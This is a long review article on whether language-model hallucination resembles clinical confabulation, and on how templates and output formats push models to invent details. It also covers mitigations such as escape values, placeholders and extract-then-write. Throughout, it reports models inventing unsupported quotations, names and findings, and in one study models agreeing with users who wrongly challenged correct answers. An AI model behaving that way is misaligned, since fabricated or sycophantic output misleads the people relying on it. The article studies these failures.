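Even a "yes" a week later doesn't prove that someone believes a detail they made up. Suppose a witness guesses that the shirt had an eagle on it and later agrees that it did. The witness may remember seeing an eagle, but may also just remember saying "eagle", or want to seem consistent. Free reports are better evidence of belief because nobody suggests the detail at the time, although the witness could still be repeating an old answer.

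The 2008 experiment makes consistency a less likely explanation. Some witnesses correctly and publicly rejected their invented events at the one-week test, yet reported them as real seven weeks later. A wish to be consistent should have made them reject the events again. More likely, they still remembered the events but had forgotten inventing them. The partial-copy model gives a similar explanation for the unstated script actions, which feel familiar for a reason the reader can't identify.

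Witnesses who are forced to answer know at first that they are guessing, though they may come to believe the guess over the following weeks. Confabulating patients believe what they say from the start. HW's adoption story is the closest to a forced answer, but he showed no sign in the interview of knowing that he was making it up.

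## How far are models like confabulating patients?

*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) calls the parallel between confabulation in Korsakoff's syndrome and model hallucination formal and "not metaphorical". On this account, patients fill gaps from schemas because their hippocampus is damaged, while models predict one token after another and have no stage for looking back. Neither patients nor models can check their own output, so both need outside help, from a carer or a fact-checker.

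The clinical half of this account doesn't match the patient studies. Patients who have lost the hippocampus on both sides don't confabulate, and experiments gave gap-filling only limited support. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, make a more modest claim. They see a similarity in behaviour but call the underlying mechanisms fundamentally different. Even the behaviour matches better in some respects than in others:

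| Feature | Confabulating patients | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mostly a question, but some patients act on false memories unasked | A prompt whose question, required field or genre calls for content |
| Plausibility | Usually high | Usually high, and mostly without a hedge |
| Origin | Mostly the patient's own past and habits | What is typical of many texts, or other material in the prompt |
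| Checking | The patient fails to reject a wrong memory | Signals of missing knowledge exist but often don't stop the answer |
| Belief | Sincere | Unknown |
| Persistence | Can last for months | Ends with the conversation unless the system stores the error |
| Discouraging guesses | Fewer false answers and more correct ones, after training | More admissions of ignorance |

Nobody appears to have given patients and models the same test. *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation* proposes a shared task for people and models, but for now each row compares patients with models using results from different experiments.

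### Plausible details with different origins

In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. When a prompt left out what the question referred to, the models stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context in only 27 of 471 answers. Hedged answers were still wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% compared with 40%).

HW's story about adopting his children made his earlier answer more coherent. In *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) looked for something similar in models. They define confabulation as an impulse to turn the available information into a consistent story, even if that means making up details. They scored replies in three collections of dialogues from 0 (not a story) to 1 (a story), using a program trained to recognise stories.

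| Collection | Author of the hallucinated replies | Hallucinated | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The hallucinated replies had higher story scores in all three datasets, but the largest difference was among replies that people wrote. In HaluEval, the difference is only about a ninth of a standard deviation. With 10,000 replies in each group, it is unlikely to be due to chance, but a reader would hardly notice it. Replies with higher story scores also tended to be more coherent, though the correlation was so weak that one score barely predicts the other. The study didn't examine whether the invented details filled slots in a template.

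Patients and models differ more clearly in where their false details come from. A patient's false answer often contains something true from the wrong time. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) gives the example of a mother who rightly remembers having children but not that they have grown up and left home. A model that invents a quotation from a fire chief draws on what is typical of thousands of stories about other fires. It has no past as a reporter from which to misplace a memory. The X-ray program that copied a comparison from another patient's report comes closer, but the detail it misplaced didn't come from its own past.

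### Does a check fail?

Theories of confabulation mostly describe a patient who recalls a wrong memory and doesn't reject it. The equivalent in a model would be some internal sign of missing knowledge that fails to prevent an answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, looked for such a sign by asking three small models 784 questions and examining their internal activity just before the first word of each answer. In two of the models, this activity was better than the question's wording at predicting whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly, by 7 and 16 percentage points. In the third, the advantage was too small to distinguish from noise.

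Kazei then altered the activity in one model, Qwen3-1.7B. Pushing it towards refusal made most wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third of these openings led to an actual refusal. Forcing the model to start with the same words worked equally well. Pushing it away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. Whether the model attempts an answer is therefore partly separate from whether it has the knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues also found this separation when they steered a model into refusing questions about people it could identify.

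Qwen's pattern of refusals resembles one seen in confabulating patients. Qwen refused 147 questions, all about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of these questions named a year. It answered all 153 questions about obscure earlier facts and got two thirds of them wrong. Patients rarely confabulated when asked what they had done on a particular date decades ago, but gave false answers to questions that people can normally answer. In both cases, the wording of the question may be a stronger cue to abstain than not knowing the answer.

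*Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's internal states reflect patterns of recall rather than truth. This is compatible with Kazei's results. A sign that recall has failed could help a model abstain, but it would not catch a false association that the model recalls easily.

Psychologists also link confabulation to poor reality monitoring, the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested this in six open-weight models using pairs of words. Either the user or the model supplied the second word, and the model then had to identify which of them it was. The models always recognised their own words when asked straight after the pair, but when asked after a whole series of pairs, they correctly identified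 only 38% of their own words and 76% of the user's. Guessing would give 50%, so the models tended to attribute their own words to the user.

Healthy people make the same kind of mistake with word pairs, so this similarity isn't specific to patients. Feedback raised the models' accuracy on their own words and lowered it on the user's words, both to 57%, so their overall accuracy barely changed. In the Granada trial, by contrast, a treatment that included feedback greatly reduced patients' confabulations.

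Neither memory problem is needed to explain the Dock Street draft, because the reporter's complete note is in the prompt while the model writes. A patient asked about yesterday has no such record.

### Compliance and belief

In PhantomFill, GPT-5.5 abstains when answering in prose but invents details when fields are required. Usman concludes that this switch reflects compliance rather than a failure of knowledge. The conclusion is convincing for this model because the input and the question stayed the same. A patient's memory loss, by contrast, would not change with the format of a form.

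Most of the open-weight models fabricated in prose as well, so their results don't separate compliance from an inability to recognise missing information. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, offer a broader version of the compliance account that might cover these models. In each of six models, they found a set of less than 0.1% of the neurons whose activity helped to predict false answers to trivia questions. Amplifying these neurons generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, such as that cats have feathers, to agree with users who wrongly challenged a correct answer, and to follow harmful instructions.

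These results suggest that inventing an answer and giving in to a user have a common cause, but the evidence is uneven. In the smaller Llama model, the neurons predicted invented answers about nonexistent things only 43% of the time, worse than neurons chosen at random. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues tested whether their predictor worked on other datasets, but not whether each dataset would separately yield the same neurons. "Compliance" is also a very broad term if it covers every attempt to answer a question.

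Compliance doesn't establish that a model knowingly states something false. *Did you lie?* (2026) notes that different beliefs can produce identical behaviour. GPT-5.5's prose answer shows that it can produce the honest response, but not that it had anything like a belief in that response when it filled in the form. Patients provide better evidence of belief, because some act on what they say by packing a suitcase or setting off for work.

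### Agents that store their mistakes

An agent with a memory can carry a false belief from one conversation to another, which an ordinary chat model can't do. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied agents that use a method called Reflexion. After each failed attempt at a task, the agent writes a note on what went wrong, and it reads its notes before the next attempt. The tasks were mostly household chores, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a coffee machine, in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld.

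Of the 50 tasks that needed at least one note, 16 had what the researchers call frozen memory, in which at least half of the later notes were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 notes for these tasks named the correct object. For the mug task, the agent wrote 14 notes about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulation repeated the correct instructions before every attempt. In another task, it kept following a search route from an earlier room layout. That task is probably the closest match to the woman with the packed suitcase, since the agent acted on information that had once been right and ignored current evidence.

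Dixit and colleagues then erased the memory before each attempt. Two of the 16 tasks, which had taken seven and eight attempts with the notes, now took one each. The agent still did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, so false notes were not the main obstacle for most tasks. The study would also count a note as a confabulation if it omitted the object's name, even if it was right about why an action failed.

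The agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. With the newer GPT-4o mini, every note named the right object, but the agent still solved only two of the tasks. When a program extracted the failures from the log to replace the agent's own diagnosis, the share of notes naming the object rose from 0% to 86%. But the new prompt also stated the task, which made the object easy to name.

### Two opposite definitions

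Dixit and colleagues use "confabulation" for an error that persists. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it in almost the opposite sense, for an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it varies with the random choices the program makes while generating it. Asked the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Their definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from bad data.

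Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word for errors that no rephrasing, change of instruction or change in random sampling corrects. If any of these produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, and if the model never answers correctly but sometimes admits uncertainty, they don't count it as a hallucination. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. The two definitions classify the same errors differently:

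| Behaviour across repeated tests | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes arbitrarily wrong | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| The same wrong answer every time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| A different wrong answer every time | Confabulation | Confabulation |

A fire chief's name that changes with every draft could count as confabulation under both definitions. "The cause is under investigation" might appear in every draft and count only under the second. Under Farquhar's definition, repeating the prompt would give evidence that the name is confabulated and that the sentence about the cause is not.

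Kim's definition causes a different problem for the study of templates. If a change of format counts as a permitted test, an invented detail that appears when the model fills in a template but not when it writes prose can't be a confabulation. This would exclude GPT-5.5's invented public reactions, the clearest effect of format in PhantomFill.

Under this definition, models confabulate much less when they are allowed to abstain. Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the wrongly answered questions counted as confabulations. Adding an instruction that invited "I don't know" reduced this to 4%, while the share counted as expressing uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. However, a single admission of uncertainty in any test condition moved a question from the first group to the second, so the models may still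 have answered many of these questions confidently most of the time.

Semantic illusions barely changed, at 62% and 64%. Another wording brought out the right answer for these errors, much as the Granada patients could often find the right memory after treatment. By this comparison, semantic illusions are more like the patients' errors than Kim's "confabulations" are.

*The Character of Confabulation* borrows the clinical terms more directly, adapting Michael Kopelman's 1987 distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulation to a small reasoning model answering trivia questions. With reasoning switched off, the model refused 69% of the questions. With reasoning on, it attempted them all and confabulated on 66%. The paper classed its answers to 29% of the questions as spontaneous confabulations and 37% as provoked. But every answer was a reply to a direct question. The "spontaneous"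 answers differ in their confidence and elaboration, which are matters of style, so they don't show whether a model would volunteer a false detail.

### True by luck

Kim's and Farquhar's definitions both require a confabulation to be wrong, but Bernecker argues that even people's confabulations can be true. For example, a hypochondriac may seem to remember, with little or no evidence, having had thyroid cancer. If they did have a cancer that nobody detected, their claim is true only by luck. Bernecker proposes a causal test, under which a confabulation, unlike a genuine memory, doesn't depend in the right way on an earlier experience or belief.

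The same test applies to unsupported details. If the fire service has opened an inquiry, "The cause is under investigation" is true, but the model would have written the same sentence if there were no inquiry. The year 2016 in the summary about the London election would pass the test if the model had learned the date in training.

The number of fabrications a researcher finds depends on whether they check a model's stories against the facts or against the notes it was given. Suppose a model writes 100 fire stories from notes that don't mention an investigation, and adds to each a sentence saying the fire service investigated. If the fire service did investigate 90 of the fires, checking the facts would turn up ten errors, but all 100 sentences would be unsupported by the notes. Counting only false statements will therefore underestimate the effect of templates most where the added detail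 is usually true.

### Patient, reader or witness?

A model filling in a required field is most like a witness who is forced to answer, since neither is given the option to abstain. Haiku's refusals even resemble the protests of witnesses told to make up whole events. The similarity ends once the answer is given, because witnesses may come to believe their inventions weeks later, and a model without stored memory has no such later stage. Kalai and colleagues prefer to compare models to students guessing in an exam, which captures the reward for answering but not the lack of an "unknown" option.

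Writing an ordinary news story is more like the recall experiments. Nobody requires a quotation, but the genre makes one likely, just as the script for a doctor's visit led students to recall actions that the story never mentioned. Unlike the model, though, those students no longer had the text. Healthy people also supply typical content without any loss of memory. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) discusses a study by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, then explained their choice by qualities such as softness or colour, which are common reasons for buying stockings.

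People without brain damage can also keep the form of an answer while inventing its content. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) collected replies from people to questions they couldn't answer. One person, asked about an American retirement account, made up a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and described it in suitable financial language. Another reply, about a database command, followed the usual pattern of naming the clause, explaining its mechanism and describing its use, but got the mechanism wrong.

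The comparison to confabulating patients fits best when a system stores a false account and acts on it, as the Reflexion agents did. It is the weakest of the three comparisons when a model invents a single quotation.

### Is "confabulation" the right word?

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, proposed "confabulation" as a more precise metaphor than "hallucination". Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, makes a similar case to doctors, arguing that "hallucination" wrongly places the error in perception. A chatbot that invents a reference hasn't perceived anything. Sui and colleagues add that "confabulation" may be less stigmatising and doesn't imply malice.

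The arguments against "confabulation" are stronger for the errors discussed here. The word comes from psychiatry and still compares a program to a patient. It suggests missing memories, but the model may have a complete source in view. It also suggests sincere belief, which nobody has established in a model. Many people take it to mean filling gaps in memory, a theory that the patient studies only partly support. Its technical meanings now conflict as well, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, still uses it for answers that vary between samples.

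A definition by Coltheart and Turner, quoted by Bortolotti, avoids some of these problems. It applies to anyone who doesn't know the answer to a question but gives one instead of saying "I don't know", without meaning to deceive. This covers healthy people, and the answer doesn't have to be false. But there does have to be a question, so the definition fits a required field better than a news story, and it leaves intent unresolved for models. In a study cited by Kim and colleagues, about 40% of researchers preferred the term "fabrication". That word can suggest deliberate deceit, but if "fabricated detail" is defined as detail that lacks support, we can use the term without assuming anything about a model's memory or beliefs.

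## Can a template or output format be changed so that nothing need be invented?

A developer or an editor can try to prevent invented details by changing the slot. They could make it optional, offer an "unknown" entry, leave it for a person to complete, or find the missing fact. Any such change must reduce how often the model invents an answer the source doesn't contain, while still letting it fill the slots the source does answer.

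### Two error rates

Call a slot answerable if the source has content for it. The two conditions then correspond to two rates:

invention rate = empty slots filled with an unsupported detail ÷ all empty slots

blank rate = answerable slots left blank ÷ all answerable slots

The Dock Street note has five answerable slots and six empty ones, so 100 notes like it would have 500 and 600. Suppose a newsroom tries two changes and gets these made-up results:

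| Version | Empty slots filled | Answerable slots left blank | Invention rate | Blank rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | 240 | 10 | 40% | 2% |
| Strict warning against inventing | 60 | 150 | 10% | 30% |
| Optional slots | 90 | 15 | 15% | 3% |

Which change is better depends on how harmful each error is. If an invention is *c* times as harmful as an omission, the warning causes 60*c* + 150 units of harm and the optional slots cause 90*c* + 15, so the warning is better only if *c* is greater than 4.5. That may be true of a quotation in a newspaper, but it is less likely for an allergy in a medical note, where an omission can also be dangerous.

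Real products can differ in the same way. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which draft a doctor's note from a conversation. A panel of AI models checked the notes, and a doctor on the research team agreed with 20 of the 21 confirmed errors in a random sample. Two of the largest groups of errors were:

| Product | Notes | Invented name or sex of the patient | Stated diagnosis missing |
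|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe A | 282 | 10 | 53 |
| Scribe B | 141 | 45 | 0 |
| Scribe C | 142 | 38 | 0 |

Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products, because Scribe A received a written transcript while the others received audio, and the counts include some repeats. But a buyer who counted only invented identities would have chosen Scribe A without learning about the missing diagnoses. Scribe A also wrote up each consultation with two ready-made templates, and at least for that product, the choice of template made little difference to the number of errors per note (0.447 and 0.461).

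Automatic checks may not reveal omissions. In a companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), AI checkers scored a flawed note below its correct version 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered detail, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. A developer who relied on such a checker could reduce invented details but increase omissions, and notice only the improvement.

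Counting filled slots is no substitute for measuring either rate. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compared model-written situation reports on disasters with professional ones. The models' drafts on Cyclone Idai covered the expected topics about as fully as the professional reports did, but their drafts on Idai and hurricanes Irma and Maria contained only 5% to 11% of the same day's official figures.

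### Optional fields and escape values

The simplest change to a data record is to let a field stay empty, either by making it optional or by allowing an escape value such as "not stated", which marks the gap explicitly. In *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset on cold spray (a way of coating surfaces with metal powder), the researchers could not tell whether a missing field meant that the article lacked the information or that the model had missed it. An escape value can also be wrong, but it shows that the model did not skip the field. *ExtractBench* (February 2026) treats a null and an absent field as separate states for a similar reason.

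Some instructions require models to invent details. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, tells models what to enter when they can't find a required value. For text, the usual entry is "#", which nobody would mistake for a fact. For a field with a fixed list of options, the model must enter the first option unless the schema sets a default. If the options for the cause of a fire were "arson", "electrical fault" and "accident", with no default, the model would have to enter "arson" whenever it couldn't find the cause.

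In PhantomFill, escape values eliminated GPT-5.5's inventions, but most open-weight models kept inventing values. Usman therefore advises developers to add an escape value to every required enum and measure whether their model uses it. The support tickets with transcripts don't show how often models would overuse an escape value, because their fields were required and didn't offer one.

Another option is to put a yes-or-no field before the fields for details. *HUGO-CS* does this for several optional processing steps, asking for the settings only after a field that records whether the step happened. This might prevent an error that Fox and colleagues found in two of the three scribes, which wrote physical-examination findings for telephone consultations. In one case the doctor said aloud that an examination was impossible, but the note still described a rash under the examination heading.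 A template could include that section only if the answer to "Did the doctor examine the patient?" is yes. However, one wrong "no" would remove every finding from a real examination, and neither study measured how often that would happen.

### Placeholders for a person to complete

Prose has no equivalent of a null value, but a draft can mark where information is missing. Draft One, a product of the police equipment company Axon, writes police reports from body-worn camera audio. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the draft contains a bracketed INSERT statement wherever the audio lacked necessary information. If an officer tries to submit a report that still contains one, the software shows an error message.

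Placeholders only work if the model notices the gap and the officer fills it honestly. The digital rights group EFF (2025) points out that officers can quickly delete them. It also reports that, at least three times, a bug let officers bypass safeguards against submitting unread drafts. EFF's main complaint was that the software kept no original draft, so nobody could check later what the officer had changed. Axon has since added an option to keep the original, but it is off by default.

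Police forces can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Deleting a placeholder doesn't count towards this total, but replacing it with new text does. That discourages officers from deleting placeholders, though it may also encourage them to write something when they have nothing to add.

The evidence here comes from a manufacturer's manual and a critic's investigation. Neither reports how often details are invented or fields are left blank, so the placeholders are a sensible design but still need testing.

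Placeholders may be harmful if the model reads them as part of its source. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a system that writes reports on computer break-ins. When the system lacks a piece of evidence, it omits that field from the model's prompt, because its designers consider a placeholder "an invitation to invent a value". They acknowledge that they did not compare this approach with a fixed template.

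### Telling the model not to infer

Adding an instruction is easier than changing the format, but the instruction can conflict with the template. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (2026) includes a prompt for police investigation reports that forbids the model to invent any facts. The next sentence of the prompt makes seven sections mandatory, including the suspect's criminal record, the evidence and the participating officer. If the case file doesn't name an officer, the model has no clear way to follow both sentences. In PhantomFill, most of the models tested with a warning still invented details when the fields were required.

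The note-writing prompt in *AegisVox* (2026), a paper on speech privacy, forbids the model to infer diagnoses, tests or treatments and allows sections to be empty, so the model can follow the template without inventing detail.

Even when the instructions are consistent, the template's designer must decide what the reader should see when information is missing. The prompts in *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) forbid inference, then tell the model to remove statements that a topic "was not mentioned". This makes a note shorter and easier to read, but a doctor who finds nothing about smoking can't tell whether nobody discussed it or the scribe missed it.

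### Finding the missing fact

A system can try to get a missing detail from the user instead of leaving the slot empty. Before writing a draft, Draft One suggests details that the officer could add by typing or speaking. The US Justice Department's COPS Office describes similar prompts in a product from another company, Truleo. Truleo's chief executive says that after a domestic call the software prompts officers for information about children, including their names and birth dates, and about any injuries. The template then serves as a list of facts to gather, like the checklist reporters use for fires.

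Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, measured the effect of asking the doctor about gaps in a medical note. Their system drafts the note, asks one short question about the most important gap and updates the note with an answer of up to five words. It then asks another question or stops. A model with access to the correct facts played the doctor. The table gives the percentage of facts in the reference note that the draft contained.

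| Questions allowed | Real visits | Test visits with passages removed | Test visits with facts made vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9 | 61.3 | 67.7 |
| 1 | 48.2 | 63.5 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 48.7 | 65.2 | 73.6 |
| 5 | 48.8 | 65.9 | 74.0 |

Asking helped most when the researchers had damaged the transcript. For the 3,000 real visits, the gain was less than two percentage points. The researchers estimated that a doctor's short answers could supply about 47% of the missing facts, which would add roughly 25 points. Another third were only in the patient's record.

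About 9% of the questions, including those in a separate test on diagnosis codes, made the result worse. Often the question was about something already settled, or the answer added nothing and the model rewrote the text anyway. In 32% of the cases that made the result worse, the simulated doctor supplied a detail, such as a dose, that the source didn't support. Asking a question can therefore lead the person answering to invent a detail instead of the writer, as happens with witnesses who have to guess. The study scored notes only for missing facts, so it doesn't show whether the model invented less when it asked questions.

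A connected patient record would supply some facts without anyone having to ask for them. In the census by Fox and colleagues, 31.3% of notes had at least one confirmed error. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a record might have prevented, the figure is 24.8%. The lower figure comes from a recalculation, not a trial, and assumes that the scribes would have used the record correctly.

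The clearest controlled test of adding data is an older study on basketball. In *Studying the Impact of Filling Information Gaps on the Output Quality*, Thomson, Zhao and Sripada (2020) trained the same system on two versions of the RotoWire tables, one close to the original and one that added the date and place of the game and each team's next fixture. They trained the system on each version from ten random starting points.

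With the extra data, the share of checkable statements that matched the tables rose from about 71% to 77%. The human writers' reports scored 92% on the same automatic check. The system also included slightly more of the facts that the human writers had chosen (40%, up from 38%), so the gain in accuracy didn't come from including less. Thomson and colleagues did not report results for the next-game sentences separately, and some of the gain may have come from the dates and stadiums.

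### Shorter texts

A model needs less padding to fill a short text. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) found that a 50-word limit reduced the share of unfaithful summaries from 7.20% to 5.04%. But a shorter summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with seven claims has a 6.8% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and a summary with five has a 4.9% chance. The improvement could therefore come entirely from making fewer claims, which might also raise the blank rate.

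*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that summaries tend to become less faithful towards the end as they get longer. Most of the models it tested showed the same decline in short summaries, so a length limit may not prevent it.

Asking a model to be brief can also make it hallucinate more. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) presents results from a benchmark by the testing company Giskard. The technology site DIGIT quotes Giskard's finding that instructions to be concise lowered "hallucination resistance" by up to 20%. This may be because correcting a false assumption in a question takes more words than accepting it. A model writing a report from a source doesn't usually have to correct a question, so the result may not apply to news stories or medical notes.

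Matching a report's length to the available facts would make more sense. Draft One does something like this by recommending a length when the transcript is brief. But even its "short" option is around 200 words, and the Dock Street note has 15. Axon gives no figures on whether officers follow the recommendation or whether it reduces errors.

### Choosing the facts before writing

A system can also choose the facts and write the text in separate steps. In extract-then-write, the model first copies the relevant passages from the source and then writes only from those. The *AegisVox* prompt combines the two steps by requiring an exact quote from the transcript with every item in the note. A program can then use a text search to check that each quote appears in the transcript.

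The search can't check whether the quote supports the item. A model could attach "Two engines came" to the claim that firefighters saved the building next door, and the quote would still pass. *AegisVox* includes the prompt in a test of speech processing, so it doesn't compare notes written with and without quotes.

The July 2026 *ExtractBench* requires similar evidence for data fields. For each value, the system should return the page and a box around the place where the value appears, which it can't do for a blank field. In the benchmark's scanned forms, 16% of the checked fields had no box, mostly because they were blank, and inventing values for such fields is the typical error on crowded forms. But the benchmark makers' own product came first, and because the benchmark compares different products, it doesn't isolate the effect of asking for evidence.

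*Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes a reporting format for X-rays and other scans but does not test it. The model would draft the conclusion from findings that a radiologist had confirmed or that were linked to evidence, and it would flag missing sections of the template.

Planning also decides the order of the facts. In *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018), a neural system chose and arranged entries from the basketball tables before it wrote the report. A plan made only of table entries can't include the next fixture, but the finished report still can, because a second model turns the plan into prose and has learned how such reports end. In the example printed in *Neural Data-to-Text Generation with Dynamic Content Planning* (2020), two planning systems both added the teams' next games, which were not in the data. Planning from available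 facts therefore prevents invention only if the writing stage can't add anything to the plan.

### Programs that drop the sentence

Older news programs can write stories without inventing details. Montfort describes a typical one as having three stages: a document planner sets the overall structure, a microplanner makes finer choices, and a realiser produces the words. The realiser follows rules and has no store of past stories to draw on.

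The Associated Press is the best-known user of such software. In 2014 it began to automate its stories on company earnings with a program from Automated Insights and figures from Zacks Investment Research. Its output grew from about 300 of these stories a quarter to about 3,000. A simplified template for an earnings story might have these rules:

| Sentence | Print only if the data include |
|---|---|
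| The company made a profit of *X* in the quarter. | The profit |
| Analysts had expected *Y* a share. | The analysts' forecast |
| The shares have risen *Z*% since January. | Both share prices |

If no analysts follow the company, the program drops the second sentence and the story still reads normally. The program can't invent a detail as long as it takes every specific fact from a data field and skips any sentence with an empty field. The basketball program by Wiseman and colleagues invented fixtures because it didn't take every specific fact from a data field.

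The data also have to distinguish a missing number from a zero. If a database stores "not yet counted" as 0, a program will report that nobody was hurt.

A story can contain no invented details and still be wrong. In July 2015, the AP published an automated story reporting that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the start of the year. They had more than doubled, but the calculation did not account for a recent seven-for-one share split.

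The main limitation of such programs is their narrow range. Somebody has to write every sentence in advance, and the facts have to arrive as structured data. An earnings template can't include the chief executive's resignation unless it has a field for it. The method suits large numbers of similar stories, such as those the BBC published in English and Welsh on the 2019 British election. Montfort notes that nobody had written such stories for individual constituencies before, so there were no good examples for a model to learn from, and the stories had to match the results.

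In basketball, *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* found that about 40% of the content of human reports had no direct match in the tables. A program could calculate some of this but would have to leave out much of the rest. Thomson and colleagues object to systems that leave out the next game, because human writers usually include it and the aim is a full report, so they add the missing data instead. *Data-to-Text Bilingual Generation* (2023) also uses the extended data, and its example report ends with each team's next game.

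### The Dock Street fire again

The following versions of the Dock Street story show what three of these methods should produce when they work. With placeholders, the draft would be:

> A warehouse on Dock Street burned on Tuesday night. Two engines responded, and nobody was hurt. [Who owns the building, and what is it used for?] [Who discovered the fire?] [Cause, and who gave it?] [Damage estimate, and who made it?] [Quotation, with name and rank?] [Background?]

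Each placeholder stands for a whole sentence, because a partly written sentence such as "Damage was estimated at [amount]" would already claim, without support, that someone had estimated the damage. But the reporter has to deal with six placeholders for a small fire, and may delete them all without reading them.

In extract-then-write, the model first copies the three sentences of the note as its evidence. It then writes:

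> A warehouse on Dock Street burned on Tuesday night. Two engines responded, and nobody was hurt.

This fills all five answerable slots and no others. The model can't add "The cause is under investigation", because no quote from the note supports it. The result is a 16-word news brief, so an editor who wants 100 words will need more reporting.

The third method is to ask. Suppose the system asks the reporter whether anyone gave a cause or a damage estimate. The reporter replies that a crew commander, Lena Hart, blamed a heater that had fallen over, and that nobody mentioned the damage. The story becomes:

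> A heater that fell over started a fire at a Dock Street warehouse on Tuesday night, crew commander Lena Hart said. Two engines responded, and nobody was hurt.

This version leaves out the damage because the reporter had no figure for it. Hart's explanation has no quotation marks because the reporter gave only the substance. Adding them would repeat the error that *The New York Times* made with Poilievre. This version is the most informative of the three, but it depends on having someone to ask. If the reporter is unavailable, the system should print the 16-word brief.

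## Which training and checking methods catch template-driven inventions?

Only people who control a template can change it, but developers can also train the model differently, and editors can check its drafts. Researchers designed most of these methods to reduce false statements of every kind, so a good overall result may be weak evidence that a method works on details the genre expects but the source doesn't provide.

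### Cleaning the texts a model learns from

Models learn to invent some details from training reports whose writers knew more than the paired source shows. An obvious remedy is to remove those details from the training texts. Ramesh and colleagues did this with chest X-ray reports in 2022, but did not report how many comparisons with earlier scans their system still made.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) provide such a count in *RA-RRG*. In their system, a language model breaks radiologists' reports into short phrases and leaves out comparisons with earlier scans. A second model, trained on those phrases, picks the ones that fit a new X-ray, and GPT-4o turns them into a report. They also ran a version that retrieved whole sentences, including comparisons. Neither version received an earlier scan. The table gives the percentage of reports that contained each word.

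| Word | Whole sentences, comparisons kept | Short phrases, comparisons removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.46 | 0.03 |
| Again | 27.94 | 0.00 |
| Prior | 24.31 | 0.98 |
| Increased | 23.43 | 19.10 |

"Increased" is a poor indicator of invented comparisons, because about a third of its uses were in the phrase "increased interstitial marking", which describes something a radiologist can see on a single scan. The other words show that the model used to fill in the template's comparison without evidence and now almost always leaves it out. The cleaned version also reported slightly more of the real findings, at about the same precision, so it didn't avoid comparisons by saying less about the patient. However, the length of the retrieved text also differed between the two versions, so cleaning may not explain all of the improvement.

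Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* that a model trained without comparisons can't make one even when it has the earlier scan. They instead alter the model's internal activity as it writes, without retraining it. They extract a signal for "comparison" from pairs of reports with and without references to the past, and try to separate it from the signals for actual findings. They then use it to steer the model away from comparisons, and can turn this steering off when an earlier scan is available.

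On one medical model, a classifier's score for references to the past fell by about a fifth, from 0.237 to 0.189. The method is more flexible than cleaning but looks much weaker, although the two studies measured different things. The objection also applies only to deleting every comparison. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) points out that these comparisons are appropriate when the radiologist has the earlier scan, so a developer could keep them in the examples that include that scan and delete them from the rest.

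A study of hospital records shows what happens without cleaning. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, had models turn an account of a patient's hospital stay into discharge instructions. Clinicians, who didn't know which version of the model had written each text, counted the errors:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Unsupported additions | Contradictions of the record |
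|---|---|---|
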